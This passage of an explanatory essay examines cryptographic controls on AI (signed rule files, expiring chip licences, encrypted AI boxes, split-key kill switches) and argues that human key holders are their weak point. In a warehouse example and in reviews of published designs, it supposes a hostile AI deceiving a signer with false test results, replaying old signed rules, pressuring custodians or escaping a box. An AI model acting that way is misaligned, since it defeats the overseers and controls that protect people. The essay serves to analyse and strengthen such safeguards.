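# Human key holders as the weak point of cryptographically enforced AI constraints

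## What is a cryptographically enforced constraint, and what does a key do in it?

A cryptographically enforced constraint is a rule on what an AI system or its hardware may do, and a mechanism outside the AI that blocks any breach unless somebody uses a secret key. The key is a number too long for anyone to guess. A key holder is a person or institution able to use the key, and custody is how holders create, store, use, replace and recover keys.

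Cryptographic constraints use old, ordinary tools. A phone installs a system update only if the update carries a valid digital signature from the right company. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) describe the same practice for firmware, operating systems and mobile applications in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Applying these tools to AI is a newer idea. Its appeal is that the rule would hold even if the AI were hostile and far cleverer than the people who wrote the rule. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that cryptography would bind even an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions. They calculate that if all 8 billion people on Earth each contributed a 128-core processor to guessing one 256-bit key, the search would take about 6 × 10^47 years.

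That figure assumes that nobody finds a shortcut better than guessing, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. Every security proof for a signature scheme rests on some unproved assumption like this, according to MIT's lecture notes *Digital Signatures* (2023). Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, lists quantum computers as a threat to today's public-key algorithms and recommends that chip designers combine several kinds of algorithm. Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only if the secret keys do not leak. Mathematics can do little to prevent leaks, because they depend on people.

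### Keys, signatures and encryption

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a linked pair of keys, a secret signing key and a public key. The second takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature. The third is the check, written V(public key, message, signature), which returns valid or invalid. The verifier is the device or program that runs the check and then permits or refuses an action.

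Anyone may know the public key, since nobody can feasibly work back from it to the signing key. This matters for devices that an adversary might open. UCSD's lecture slides *Digital signatures* give the example of a bank that verifies a customer's cheques. If the bank and the customer share one secret, a thief who breaks into the bank's servers can forge cheques. If the bank stores only the customer's public key, the thief learns nothing that helps forge them.

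In practice, a hash function first condenses the file, whatever its length, into a short digest, and the signer signs the digest rather than the whole file. Good hash functions make it infeasible to find two files with the same digest, so changing one character of a signed file makes the signature invalid.

Encryption, by contrast, makes data unreadable, and a decryption key makes it readable again. Fully homomorphic encryption, a computationally demanding variety, lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout, so the computer's owner sees neither the inputs nor the results.

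A key stored as a file on a laptop is easy to copy, so careful holders keep it inside a dedicated chip, often in a USB device. The chip that Wang and colleagues describe can only generate a key pair, export the public key, and sign any digest it receives. No command exports the secret key, so malware on the attached computer cannot copy it. But the chip does not prevent people from misusing the key, because it will sign the digest of a reckless rule too.

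### Three kinds of constraint

Published proposals differ a good deal in detail, but most of them constrain an AI through signed rules, chip licences or encrypted outputs.

With signed rules, a device sits between the AI and whatever the AI controls, and loads only rules that carry a valid signature. It checks each of the AI's commands against those rules. In Wang and colleagues' design, the device replaces a forbidden command with a safe one. For example, if the AI orders a car to steer too sharply for its speed, the device substitutes the maximum permitted angle. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that do office work. A staff member signs a sequence of instructions in advance, and a gate lets the agent use a tool only when the request fits the current instruction.

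Chip licences constrain the hardware instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation and then expire, and compares them to temporary passwords. Petrie (2024) sets out one version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, where a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week's use for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. A regulator signs the file, the chip checks the signature against a public key in its firmware, and a meter counts down the cycles. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new licence.

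If the key holder does nothing, a signed rule stays in force, but a chip licence expires. Petrie (2025) explains that expiry is preferable for chips because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Encrypting an AI's outputs limits what information people can get from it. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined a box that could hold a dangerous AI until it had modified itself into a version that passes an automatic test of friendliness. The AI would run entirely under homomorphic encryption, and its outputs would stay unreadable until someone with the decryption key chose to decrypt them. Nobody can build this today for a system of significant size. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a LessWrong post, estimates that it would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the normal amount of computation. That estimate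 is rough, since the post's own example (nine seconds to multiply two encrypted numbers, against nanoseconds for plain ones) implies a factor in the billions. Either figure would make training a large model impractical.

### A signed speed limit, from start to finish

Suppose an AI drives a heavy vehicle around a warehouse. The AI chooses the route and the speed, but its commands reach the motor only through a small controller, which caps every command at the limit in its rule file. A safety officer holds the signing key on a USB device. The manufacturer has built the matching public key into the controller.

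1. The officer writes a rule file that reads "limit 10 km/h, version 7".
2. The officer's computer calculates the digest of the file, the USB device signs the digest, and the officer attaches the signature to the file.
3. The file travels to the controller over the warehouse network. The AI may be able to read and alter everything on that network.
4. The controller runs V on its public key, the file and the signature. The result is valid and the version number is higher than the last one, so the controller loads the rule.
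5. The AI orders 40 km/h. The vehicle moves at 10.

Suppose the AI tries to go faster. It can write its own file, "limit 60 km/h, version 8", but it has no signature to attach, and V returns invalid for any signature it makes up. If it copies the signature from version 7 onto the new file, V still returns invalid because the digests differ. Being more intelligent does not help, provided the signature scheme has no flaw.

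In a third attempt, the AI resends a file it kept from months ago, when the officer signed "limit 30 km/h, version 3" for a test in an empty yard. V returns valid because the officer did sign the file. The standard definition of a secure signature does not cover such replays, according to UCSD's slides. The attempt fails only because the controller refuses any file whose version number is not higher than the last. Petrie's chip licences also need protection against replays. The 2024 design rejects old serial numbers, and the 2025 design has the chip generate a fresh random number that the next licence must match.

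The officer is the remaining weak point. Suppose a message arrives with false test results for new brakes and a request for a limit of 60 km/h. The officer finds the results convincing and signs "limit 60 km/h, version 8". V returns valid, and the vehicle drives at 60 km/h among pedestrians. The controller would have behaved the same way if the officer had taken a bribe, signed under threat, or approved a file that an infected computer displayed as "limit 10 km/h".

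### Breaking the cryptography and misusing the key

The check V(public key, message, signature) returns only valid or invalid, and none of its inputs carries any information about why the holder signed. If an honest officer and a bribed one sign the same file, both signatures are valid, and no improvement to V could distinguish them. Long before anyone applied the point to AI, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) argued in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* that a digital signature shows nothing about the signer's intentions. Weng and colleagues make a similar point about the cryptographic servers that companies use now, which control how a key operation runs but have no information about why someone requested it.

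MIT's notes formally define the security of a signature scheme as a game. An adversary receives the public key and may request signatures on any number of messages it chooses. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message it didn't request. A scheme is secure if every adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning. The definition therefore assumes that the signer will sign anything the adversary requests, and a secure scheme only makes it infeasible to produce signatures on other messages. If the officer signed "limit 60 km/h", that file counts as one of the requests, so the signature is not a forgery and the scheme is working as designed.

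| Event in the warehouse | Result of V | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes up a signature | Invalid | Nothing |
| The AI finds a mathematical shortcut and computes a signature that the officer never made | Valid | The cryptography |
| A thief obtains the signing key and signs a new limit | Valid | Custody |
| The AI resends an old limit, and the controller ignores version numbers | Valid | The controller's design |
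| The officer signs a dangerous limit | Valid | The officer's judgement, honesty or freedom to refuse |

Cooper and colleagues make the same distinctions for ordinary software, listing insecure cryptography, theft of the signing key and the signing of malicious code as separate threats. A longer key or a better algorithm helps with the first but does not stop an authorised person from signing malicious code.

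Proposals for AI do not always distinguish between these failures. Wang and colleagues list nine ways their system might fail, including a leaked signing key. They regard that path as closed because the key never leaves its chip and they exclude physical attacks. Their list does not include an authorised signer approving a dangerous rule. They come closest to addressing this when they assume that humans can write adequate rules and suggest that several people could be required to sign. Their argument may well be sound about attempts to break the system, but it barely addresses misuse of the key.

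### What a holder can and cannot take back

Others can partly contain the harm done by misusing a signing key. They can revoke the key, so verifiers stop accepting its signatures, or a new officer can sign "limit 10 km/h, version 9". Cooper and colleagues count revocation among the normal practices of code signing, and the documentation that Petrie quotes for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, lists key revocation among the functions that protect its firmware. But revocation can't undo a collision that has already happened, and it works only once notice of it reaches the verifier. A chip owner who has stockpiled valid licences may be able to keep using them. And where the manufacturer has wired the public key into the silicon, as in Petrie's 2025 design, nobody can change it afterwards.

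Misuse of a decryption key cannot be corrected this way. Once a holder has decrypted an AI's output, whoever reads it knows what it contains and can pass it on. There is also no verifier to instruct, because anyone who has both the encrypted data and the key can decrypt the data in private, on any computer. A new key therefore protects only what the system produces from then on. If the encrypted data are the AI itself, one decryption yields a working copy outside the box.

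Using a signing key also leaves evidence, whereas using a decryption key may leave no record. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that the recipient of a signature can use it to show a third party who signed. Strictly, though, the signature identifies the key rather than the person, so a thief's signature looks just like the owner's.

### Prevention and detection

Prevention here means making a violation impossible or computationally infeasible. Detection means noticing a violation, or preparations for one, so that people can respond. A signature by itself is a means of detection, since NIST describes its purpose as detecting unauthorised changes to data and confirming who signed. It helps with prevention only if a verifier checks it before an action goes ahead and blocks the action when the signature is invalid. Weng and colleagues include both prevention and detection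 in their system for office agents, which checks each action beforehand and keeps a log that auditors can read afterwards.

In the warehouse, the controller prevents the AI from changing the limit as long as the AI has neither the signing key nor the officer's help, but it doesn't prevent the officer from changing it. Whether anyone notices the new limit before the vehicle hits somebody depends on who else reads the rule file and how soon.

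## Who holds the keys in published designs?

The warehouse had one safety officer with one signing key, but published designs are usually less specific about who holds the keys. They specify the chip and the signature algorithm in detail, then describe the key holder in a sentence or two, as a regulator, a policy-making body or a group of states. The damage a bad holder could do varies greatly between designs, depending mostly on how many holders have to act together and what the machine does when none of them acts.

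### Governable AI

Wang and colleagues call the device that checks an AI's commands the rule enforcement module. People who can't program can write its rules in near-ordinary language, because the module contains an interpreter that turns them into a formal version. An engine in the module then applies the rules. For self-driving cars, Wang and colleagues suggest that transport specialists would draft the rules and a government traffic agency would approve them.

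The design has two signing keys. The agency signs rules with one, and the module's developer signs the module's software with the other. The developer's key is at least as dangerous as the agency's, because anyone who has it could sign a version of the module that ignores the rules.

Each key has its own signing terminal, a computer that stays offline and can remain switched off between signings. The key is stored in a USB device that the signer holds personally. In the basic version, one person can take the device to the terminal and sign a new rule alone. Wang and colleagues also offer an optional threshold scheme in which any t of n authorised people must sign, which they compare to a majority vote in parliament. They don't propose values for t and n or explain how to choose the signers.

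Wang and colleagues base their security argument on three assumptions. H1 is that the AI and the system it controls are on separate devices. H2 is that the AI can attack only through software and networks, which leaves physical attacks out of scope. H3 is that humans can write a reasonable set of rules that would keep the AI from threatening society if fully enforced. They then list nine possible attack paths and answer each. Several answers rely on a trusted platform, meaning a security chip and software that check each program's signature before running it.

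| Path | Attack | Answer from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Someone exploits a bug in the module | Keep the code small, test it exhaustively and verify it formally |
| P2 | The rules have gaps | Assumption H3 |
| P3 | The AI goes round the module | The operating system lets only the module command the machinery |
| P4 | The AI alters the module | The platform checks the module's signature |
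| P5 | The AI alters the operating system | The platform checks the operating system too |
| P6 | The AI attacks the platform | The platform protects itself, given H2 |
| P7 | The AI alters the signing software | A platform inside the signing terminal checks it |
| P8 | The AI alters a rule file | The signature becomes invalid |
| P9 | The signing key leaks | The key never leaves its chip, given H2 |

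Many of these answers depend on one another. P3, P4, P5 and P7 all depend on whether the platform is sound, and P8 depends on the module, the signing software and the key. The remaining assumptions are that the module has no bugs, the platform is sound, the rules are good and the key is safe.

Wang and colleagues describe P9 as "technically completely blocked", which is fair only for software copying the key out of the chip. They also write that the chip keeps the key from being misused throughout its life, but nothing in the design supports this, since the chip signs whatever it receives. H2 doesn't prevent misuse either, because it limits what the AI may do and the danger here comes from people. A thief who takes the USB device from a signer's desk can use the key without copying it, unless a PIN or a similar lock prevents this.

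Surprisingly, none of the nine paths involves a deceived signer, even though Wang and colleagues expect their AI to plan attacks that involve deception. They also reject human oversight as a safeguard, partly because people need at least 100 milliseconds to react and partly because a hostile AI could subvert it. The objection about speed doesn't apply to a signer, who may have days to consider a new rule, but the objection about subversion does.

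### The Governable AI proof

Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that their mechanism is unbreakable under its assumptions, but at one step the proof stops accounting for the key holder.

H3 enters the proof as a statement that a safe rule exists. They call this rule qr. Whatever command c the AI gives in whatever state s, the module's correction of c under qr is acceptable:

rectify(c, qr, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

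Premise L4 then describes what happens when the module loads a rule. With sk for the signing key and pk for the matching public key, it reads:

verify(sign(hash(qr), sk), pk) = hash(qr)

In this notation, "verify" returns the digest the signer signed, and the module compares it with the digest of the file it received. Step S4 of the proof follows from L4 and states that r = qr, where r is the rule the module has loaded. The remaining steps are that the module applies r, that r is the safe rule, and that every command that reaches the machinery is therefore acceptable.

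As printed, L4 can't support step S4, because it doesn't contain r and implies only that qr equals qr. This is probably a slip. L3, the matching premise for the module's software, has the signed software on the left and the loaded software on the right, so L4 presumably should end in hash(r). With that correction, the step is valid.

The corrected premise still has qr on the left, however, which means that it takes for granted that the holder signed the safe rule. A neutral version would use x for whatever rule the holder signed:

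verify(sign(hash(x), sk), pk) = hash(r), and therefore r = x

So the module loads the rule that the holder signed. Proving the conclusion about acceptable commands also requires x = qr, which doesn't follow from any fact about keys or hash functions. It doesn't follow from H3 either, because H3 is only the claim that a safe rule exists and that humans can write it, not that the holder will sign it.

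In the warehouse example, suppose qr is "limit 10 km/h". False brake tests again deceive the officer, who signs "limit 60 km/h". Both x and r are then the 60 km/h rule. Every premise about keys, digests and software remains true, but the vehicle drives at 60 km/h.

Wang and colleagues defend H3 by pointing out that nobody has to write perfect rules for all time, since signers can replace them as risks change. That makes H3 easier to believe, but each update reopens the gap, because x = qr has to hold at every signing and not only the first.

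If its assumptions hold, the corrected proof gives a useful guarantee that the AI can't swap the holder's rule for another one. The prototype tests support the same limited claim. When Wang and colleagues altered a rule file after signing, the operating system would not open it. In another test, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across grid maps. On the largest maps, its success rate was 10% alone and 100% with the module checking each step. Neither test involved a person deciding whether to sign something.

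### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design for international agreements on AI chips in which major states or groups of states, rather than individuals, would hold the signing keys. Each chip would carry a "guarantee processor", a secure component that can enforce a ruleset on the main chip. The rules would arrive as firmware updates signed by the key holders, called "approvers". The manufacturer would load the approvers' public keys into each processor during assembly.

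In the basic configuration, every approver must sign each update. Updates expire after three months in the paper's example, though the earliest versions might last only one month so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. A clock on the device tracks the time, and the chip locks down if no new update arrives before the old one expires.

Suppose that blocs A, B and C are the approvers and that ruleset 5 expires at the end of March. If B and C want a dangerously loose ruleset 6, A can stop them by refusing to sign. Any single honest approver can therefore block a bad rule, which is a much stronger position than that of an agency with one signer. But A can block a good rule just as easily, so, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the approver with the highest tolerance for risk decides how strict the system can be.

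An approver could also harm the others by refusing to sign. If A refuses to sign anything, ruleset 5 expires and chips everywhere stop. A would normally suffer along with the others, but Aarne and Petrie consider the case where A has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. A could then shut down its rivals' chips by withholding its signature. To prevent this, they let some fraction of the approvers extend the current ruleset. In the simplest case, one signature is enough.

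A dishonest holder could use the extension to violate the agreement without breaking any cryptography. If new evidence of danger persuades A, B and C to sign a stricter ruleset 6, A could also secretly sign an extension of ruleset 5 and install it in some of its own data centres. The chips there would verify A's signature and keep applying the old rules, because they cannot detect that ruleset 6 exists.

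Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies and find a weakness in each:

- Extensions could require more signatures. If two of the three blocs have to sign, A needs an accomplice. But any two blocs could then refuse an extension together and make demands of the third.
- Chips could prove remotely which ruleset they are running, and refuse to return to an older one. A could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit and move them to a secret data centre.
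- Each approver's signing key could itself sit inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting rulesets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Numbering the signatures is the most interesting of these ideas because it constrains the holder as well as the AI. It would stop a holder from secretly signing two things at once, though all the holders could still agree to sign one bad thing.

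As an alternative to unanimity, Aarne and Petrie discuss voting, where an update needs t of n votes and large states may have several votes each. They warn that other states could collude against any major state that lacks enough votes to block new rules. They put the number needed to block at n − t (they write k for t), which is one too few, so a state that negotiated for n − t votes would wrongly believe it had a veto. With ten votes in total and seven needed, for example, a state with three votes can't block anything, because the other seven are enough. It needs four, or n − t + 1.

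In the same report, Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement for chip licences. A licence signed by any one of a set of major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so chips would shut down only if all of those states agreed to withhold their signatures. This protects chip owners from abuse, but it also lets one bribed or careless key holder keep a dangerous data centre running. Increasing the number of required signatures, t, guards better against reckless permission but worse against unfair refusal, and no choice of t guards against both equally well.

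Aarne and Petrie don't assume that approvers are honest. They assume that approvers are states with interests, and they model the choice between keeping and breaking an agreement as a game between two powers. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. Let U be the value of winning an unrestricted AI race, D the probability that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and W the probability that the first state to defect wins it, assuming that a race follows as soon as the other side notices. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as

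U × (1 − D) × W < 1

With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, a state should keep its word unless it rates its chance of winning above 74%. If U rises to 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. Both inputs are judgement calls, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to U. The model also treats each state as a single player. In practice, an official or small team would hold a state's key, and their interests may differ from the state's. The appendix on approvers doesn't discuss who the key holders would be.

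How often holders have to sign also matters. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the same kind of hardware, suggested that authorities should be able to update the rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI emergency. That is about 13,000 times as often as once a quarter. Governments might spend weeks negotiating and reviewing a quarterly signing, but they couldn't do that every ten minutes, and signers couldn't keep their terminals switched off between uses. Most of the messages could repeat the existing rules, so people might need to act only when something changed. In an emergency, though, they would have minutes to decide, or would have to let software use the key for them. Dalrymple also wanted the quorum of signers to be able to change its own membership rules, which would let a national scheme grow into an international one without new chips, but would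 also let anyone who captured the quorum keep control of it permanently.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie, a co-author of the report on guarantees, has a separate design for chip licences that puts thousands of small security blocks inside each AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. It has its own meter, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and its own random number, or nonce. The block works only after an authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.

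The large number of blocks protects against physical attack, because an attacker would have to defeat a majority of them without damaging the chip. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage of attackers in computer security, who need to find only one weakness. But the signing key restores that advantage. All blocks with the same public key accept licences signed with the same key, so whoever gets that key can unlock every one of them without touching the hardware. Petrie acknowledges that a stolen key would allow unlimited valid licences and bypass the off-switch completely.

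Petrie covers protection of the key in a few lines of a table. To guard against theft, Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, keeping it in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys), and giving different batches of chips different keys. Separate keys would limit a thief to one batch, which is important when nobody can change the public key in a finished chip. To guard against deletion, which would permanently disable the chips, Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places. These measures are sensible, but Petrie doesn't specify how many parties should have to cooperate, or how to keep the backups from giving thieves more chances to steal the key.

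The paper gives even less attention to the authoriser's judgement. A footnote places how authorisation decisions are made outside the paper's scope, and names domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers. The key protections therefore guard only against outsiders, and would not stop a regulator from approving a licence after reading a false account of what the chips are for.

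In practice, no regulator would read most of the licence requests. To estimate how often nonces might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or roughly 23,000 a second. If each needs its own signature, software has to do the signing, and people instead decide which chips or owners go on the list that the software will serve. Anyone who can edit that list is effectively a key holder, even if they never handle the key.

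### Encrypted AI

In the encrypted designs the holder has a decryption key, and the danger is that someone reads what they shouldn't.

Christiano's design in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* limits what the key holder decrypts. Once the AI has written its encrypted answer, the operators destroy the AI. An automatic arbiter then applies the friendliness test to the encrypted answer, and the holder decrypts a single bit that shows only whether the answer passed. Nobody decrypts anything else unless it did. In that case, the operators run the approved program, also under encryption, and the holder decrypts only its output.

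Christiano asks for the AI to be well isolated from the key, but doesn't say who should keep it. The scheme works if the key holder decrypts only what the arbiter has approved. One commenter on the post pointed out that a curious holder might decrypt a rejected answer just to see what it was. Christiano agreed that this was a problem and suggested destroying the original key, keeping only a restricted one that could decrypt legitimate outputs and nothing else. He conceded that no existing system included such a key. At one point he thought it was probably impossible with ordinary computers, though perhaps possible with quantum ones.

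He also wrote that if the AI in the box did productive work for society, somebody would almost certainly let it out, even if it never sent a message. The scheme is meant to stop the AI from communicating, but that would not prevent this kind of release, because the pressure on the key holder would come from other people who wanted what the AI could produce.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which several people each run a calculation on their own share of the data and learn nothing about the whole. This is much faster, and a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, took about three times as long as the same program without protection. The method requires no unproved mathematical assumption, but the post's simplified account assumes that everyone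 follows the protocol. In its example of a secret shared among three people, one share reveals nothing, even to an adversary with unlimited computing power, but any two people can combine their shares to recover the secret.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, another forum proposal, gives the holders much more to do. The AI would run under homomorphic encryption, and its operators would split the key so that t of n shares are needed to send it a readable question or to read its answer. The shares would be combined only inside an obfuscated program, which hides its own workings, so that no person ever saw the whole key. The holders, a diverse and secret group, would monitor the AI's inputs and outputs and destroy their shares if they saw signs of bad behaviour. Once fewer than t shares were left, nobody could communicate with the AI again. With nine holders and a threshold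 of five, for instance, five would have to destroy their shares.

The kill switch works by making the key to the encrypted AI unrecoverable, so no copy of a destroyed share must survive. Petrie's advice to keep backups in several places suits an off-switch, where losing the key would be a disaster for everyone who depends on the chips. If a custodian of the encrypted AI's key took the same sensible precaution, the spare copy would stop the kill switch from working.

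A commenter objected that the custodians have to see the AI's unencrypted output to judge it, which makes them an easier target than the encryption. The author agreed: "Humans are the weakest link. This scheme isn't able to solve that." The author claimed only that the proposal would be a marginal improvement on a physical off-switch and would make the AI harder to steal.

Another commenter suggested that the AI might threaten enough custodians to get its way. The author replied that the AI would first have to break the encryption or manipulate people covertly, and would also have to identify the anonymous custodians. Secrecy probably helps against threats, but it helps less against manipulation, because an AI whose answers reach every custodian can influence them all without knowing their names. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the custodians are competent, independent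 of one another or still alive. The author lists the choice of custodians and the definition of bad behaviour among the proposal's unsolved problems.

### The designs compared

The two encrypted designs have separate rows below because they ask such different things of their holders.

| Design | What the key permits | Who holds it, and how many must act | If nobody uses the key | What the design assumes about holders |
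|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governable AI, by Wang and colleagues | New rules; with a second key, new module software | A policy-making body and a developer; one signer each, or optionally t of n | The current rules stay in force | They can write safe rules and will sign only those |
| Flexible guarantees, by Aarne and Petrie | New rulesets and extensions of old ones | Major states or blocs; all of them for a new ruleset, as few as one for an extension | The ruleset expires and the chips lock down | They follow their own interests, and at least one will refuse a bad rule |
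| Embedded off-switches, by Petrie | Continued use of AI chips | A regulator or treaty members; a quorum of unstated size | The chips stop | They keep the key safe; how they decide is out of scope |
| Encrypted box, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* | Reading the AI's output | Not specified | The output stays unreadable | They decrypt only what the arbiter approves |
| Split-key scheme, in *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* | Sending questions to the AI and reading its answers | Secret custodians; t of n | The AI can't communicate | They recognise bad behaviour, destroy their shares in time and keep no copies |

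## What does splitting a key among several people guarantee?

Most of these designs let several people share control of a key, though often only as an option or a recommendation. When control is shared, an attacker who bribes or fools one holder gains nothing unless others go along. How much more sharing guarantees depends on how many people hold shares (n), how many of them must cooperate to use the key (t), and whether anyone ever has to reassemble the whole key.

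*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the standard method with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks, and each scientist holds a single number no longer than the secret itself.

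### A 2-of-3 example

Suppose the warehouse company replaces its safety officer with three, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and wants any two of them to be able to recover a secret key. The key in this example is 13. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts: 18 becomes 1, and −4 becomes 13. (Shamir's method uses a prime number here because division works reliably only modulo a prime.)

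Someone picks a random number between 0 and 16, in this case 5, and uses it as the slope of a line that passes through the secret at x = 0:

f(x) = 13 + 5x (mod 17)

Each officer receives one point on the line as a share:

- Ana gets f(1) = 18, which becomes 1.
- Ben gets f(2) = 23, which becomes 6.
- Chloe gets f(3) = 28, which becomes 11.

Two points determine a line, so any two officers can recover the secret. Ana and Ben subtract their shares and find that the line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 per step. They go back one step from Ana's point and get 1 − 5 = −4, which becomes 13. As a formula, the secret is twice Ana's share minus Ben's. Ana and Chloe can also find the secret this way, since their shares differ by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step.

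Ana can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone, even with a faster computer. She knows that the line passes through 1 at x = 1, but the slope would be 1 if the secret were 0, 0 if it were 1, and 16 if it were 2. Every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, and all 17 slopes were equally likely. The shares must be remainders for this to work. If Ben had received the plain number 23, he could have worked out that the secret was odd, because 23 minus twice any whole number is odd.

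A real key has far more possible values, but the same argument applies. The argument relies on no unproved assumption, though the signature scheme that uses the key relies on one.

Higher thresholds need a curve with more bends. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a NIST bulletin (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), gives a 3-of-5 example using the parabola 6 + 9x + 8x² modulo 11, which takes at least three points to determine. In general, a t-of-n scheme uses a random curve whose highest power of x is t − 1.

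Recovery goes wrong if somebody lies. Suppose Chloe reports 12 instead of 11. She and Ana then recover 4, which doesn't look suspicious. Chloe knows she added 1, so she can correct the result and learn the true secret, while Ana has only the wrong number. Brandão and colleagues mention a remedy called verifiable secret sharing, which lets the holders check results that depend on one another's shares.

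### Using the key without rebuilding it

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque. Shamir pointed out that the device contains no secret of its own, so it needs no protection against inspection.

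That is true between signings, but during a signing the device has the whole key. If someone has tampered with its software, it can copy the key while signing a single legitimate cheque, and whoever collects the copy can then sign anything without any executive's help. The person who created the key and dealt out the shares is another weak point, because that person knew the whole key before splitting it.

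Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each officer picks a random line and sends every other officer the line's value at that officer's position. Each officer then adds the values they received to the value of their own line at their own position.

| Line | Value for Ana (x = 1) | Value for Ben (x = 2) | Value for Chloe (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's: 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben's: 7 + 9x | 16 | 8 | 0 |
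| Chloe's: 2 + 11x | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The totals are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 13 + 5x. The secret is 4 + 7 + 2 = 13, but nobody has calculated that sum, and each officer knows only one of the three numbers. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, July 2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, sets conditions for this kind of setup. At least one participant must be honest, and all of them must commit to their random numbers before anyone reveals anything. Otherwise the last to choose could steer the total.

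The officers can also sign without bringing their shares together. In an unrealistically simple scheme, the signature could be the key multiplied by the file's digest. If the digest is 3, the correct signature is 13 × 3 = 39, which becomes 5. Ana multiplies her share by 3 and gets 3. Ben does the same and gets 18, which becomes 1. Anyone can combine the two results with the formula from before, twice Ana's minus Ben's, to get the correct signature, 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, without the key, 13, ever appearing on any computer.

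This toy scheme is unsafe because anyone could divide 5 by 3 and find the key. Some real threshold signatures work in much the same way, but they use mathematical objects that nobody knows a feasible way to divide. According to *DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018), which describes a blockchain that relies on these signatures, the same shares can produce any number of signatures without anyone recovering the key.

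Several companies already sell this kind of custody for cryptocurrency, but official standards are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited researchers to submit designs for signing, decryption and key generation. Full submissions come after the third round of preliminary talks, which NIST scheduled for 30 September to 13 October 2026. Brandão and colleagues had warned earlier that a threshold scheme isn't automatically safer than a single well-guarded key, because it adds devices and connections that someone could attack.

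### One joint signature or several counted ones

A simpler arrangement gives each holder an ordinary signing key instead of a share, and the verifier counts valid signatures until it reaches t. Cryptocurrency users call this multisig. The approvers in Aarne and Petrie's flexible guarantees would work this way, since every chip stores each approver's public key.

An attacker needs t holders under either arrangement, but a threshold signature looks like any other signature to the verifier, so the chip stores one public key and runs one check. That suits Petrie's off-switch, whose public key is permanent, because the holders could admit a new member or raise the threshold without changing any chips. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) describes the same advantage for Bitcoin, where holders of a threshold key can change who is entitled to sign without recording a transaction.

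The drawback of a threshold signature is that the chip can't tell whether five people signed or one person who has the whole key. A regulator could announce a 5-of-7 scheme and secretly keep a complete copy of the key, and every licence would still verify. Colleagues who trust one another may not mind this, but rival states probably would. For them, having the chip count separate signatures seems better, because each state can see in the chip's own records that its key was among those required. Threshold signatures can be made to show who took part, though. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable schemes, which identify every signer, from private ones, which reveal neither the signers nor the threshold. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who later has to trace a dishonest key holder.

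If a thief steals one share of a threshold key, the holders can also refresh their shares, which makes the stolen share worthless. A stolen copy of one holder's ordinary signing key stays useful until verifiers stop accepting that key.

A decryption key leaves fewer options, because no verifier counts signatures. The holders must either split the key itself or lock it inside a trusted device that counts approvals, and that device becomes a single point of failure.

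Signing keys are harder to split if they must resist attacks by quantum computers. Porechna reports that hash-based signatures, one family designed to resist such attacks, are impractical to split among holders. Lattice-based signatures, another such family, can be split, but the methods are still at the research stage. For a chip designer who follows Petrie's advice to prepare for quantum attacks, counted signatures may therefore be the only mature way to involve several holders.

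### The formal guarantees and where they end

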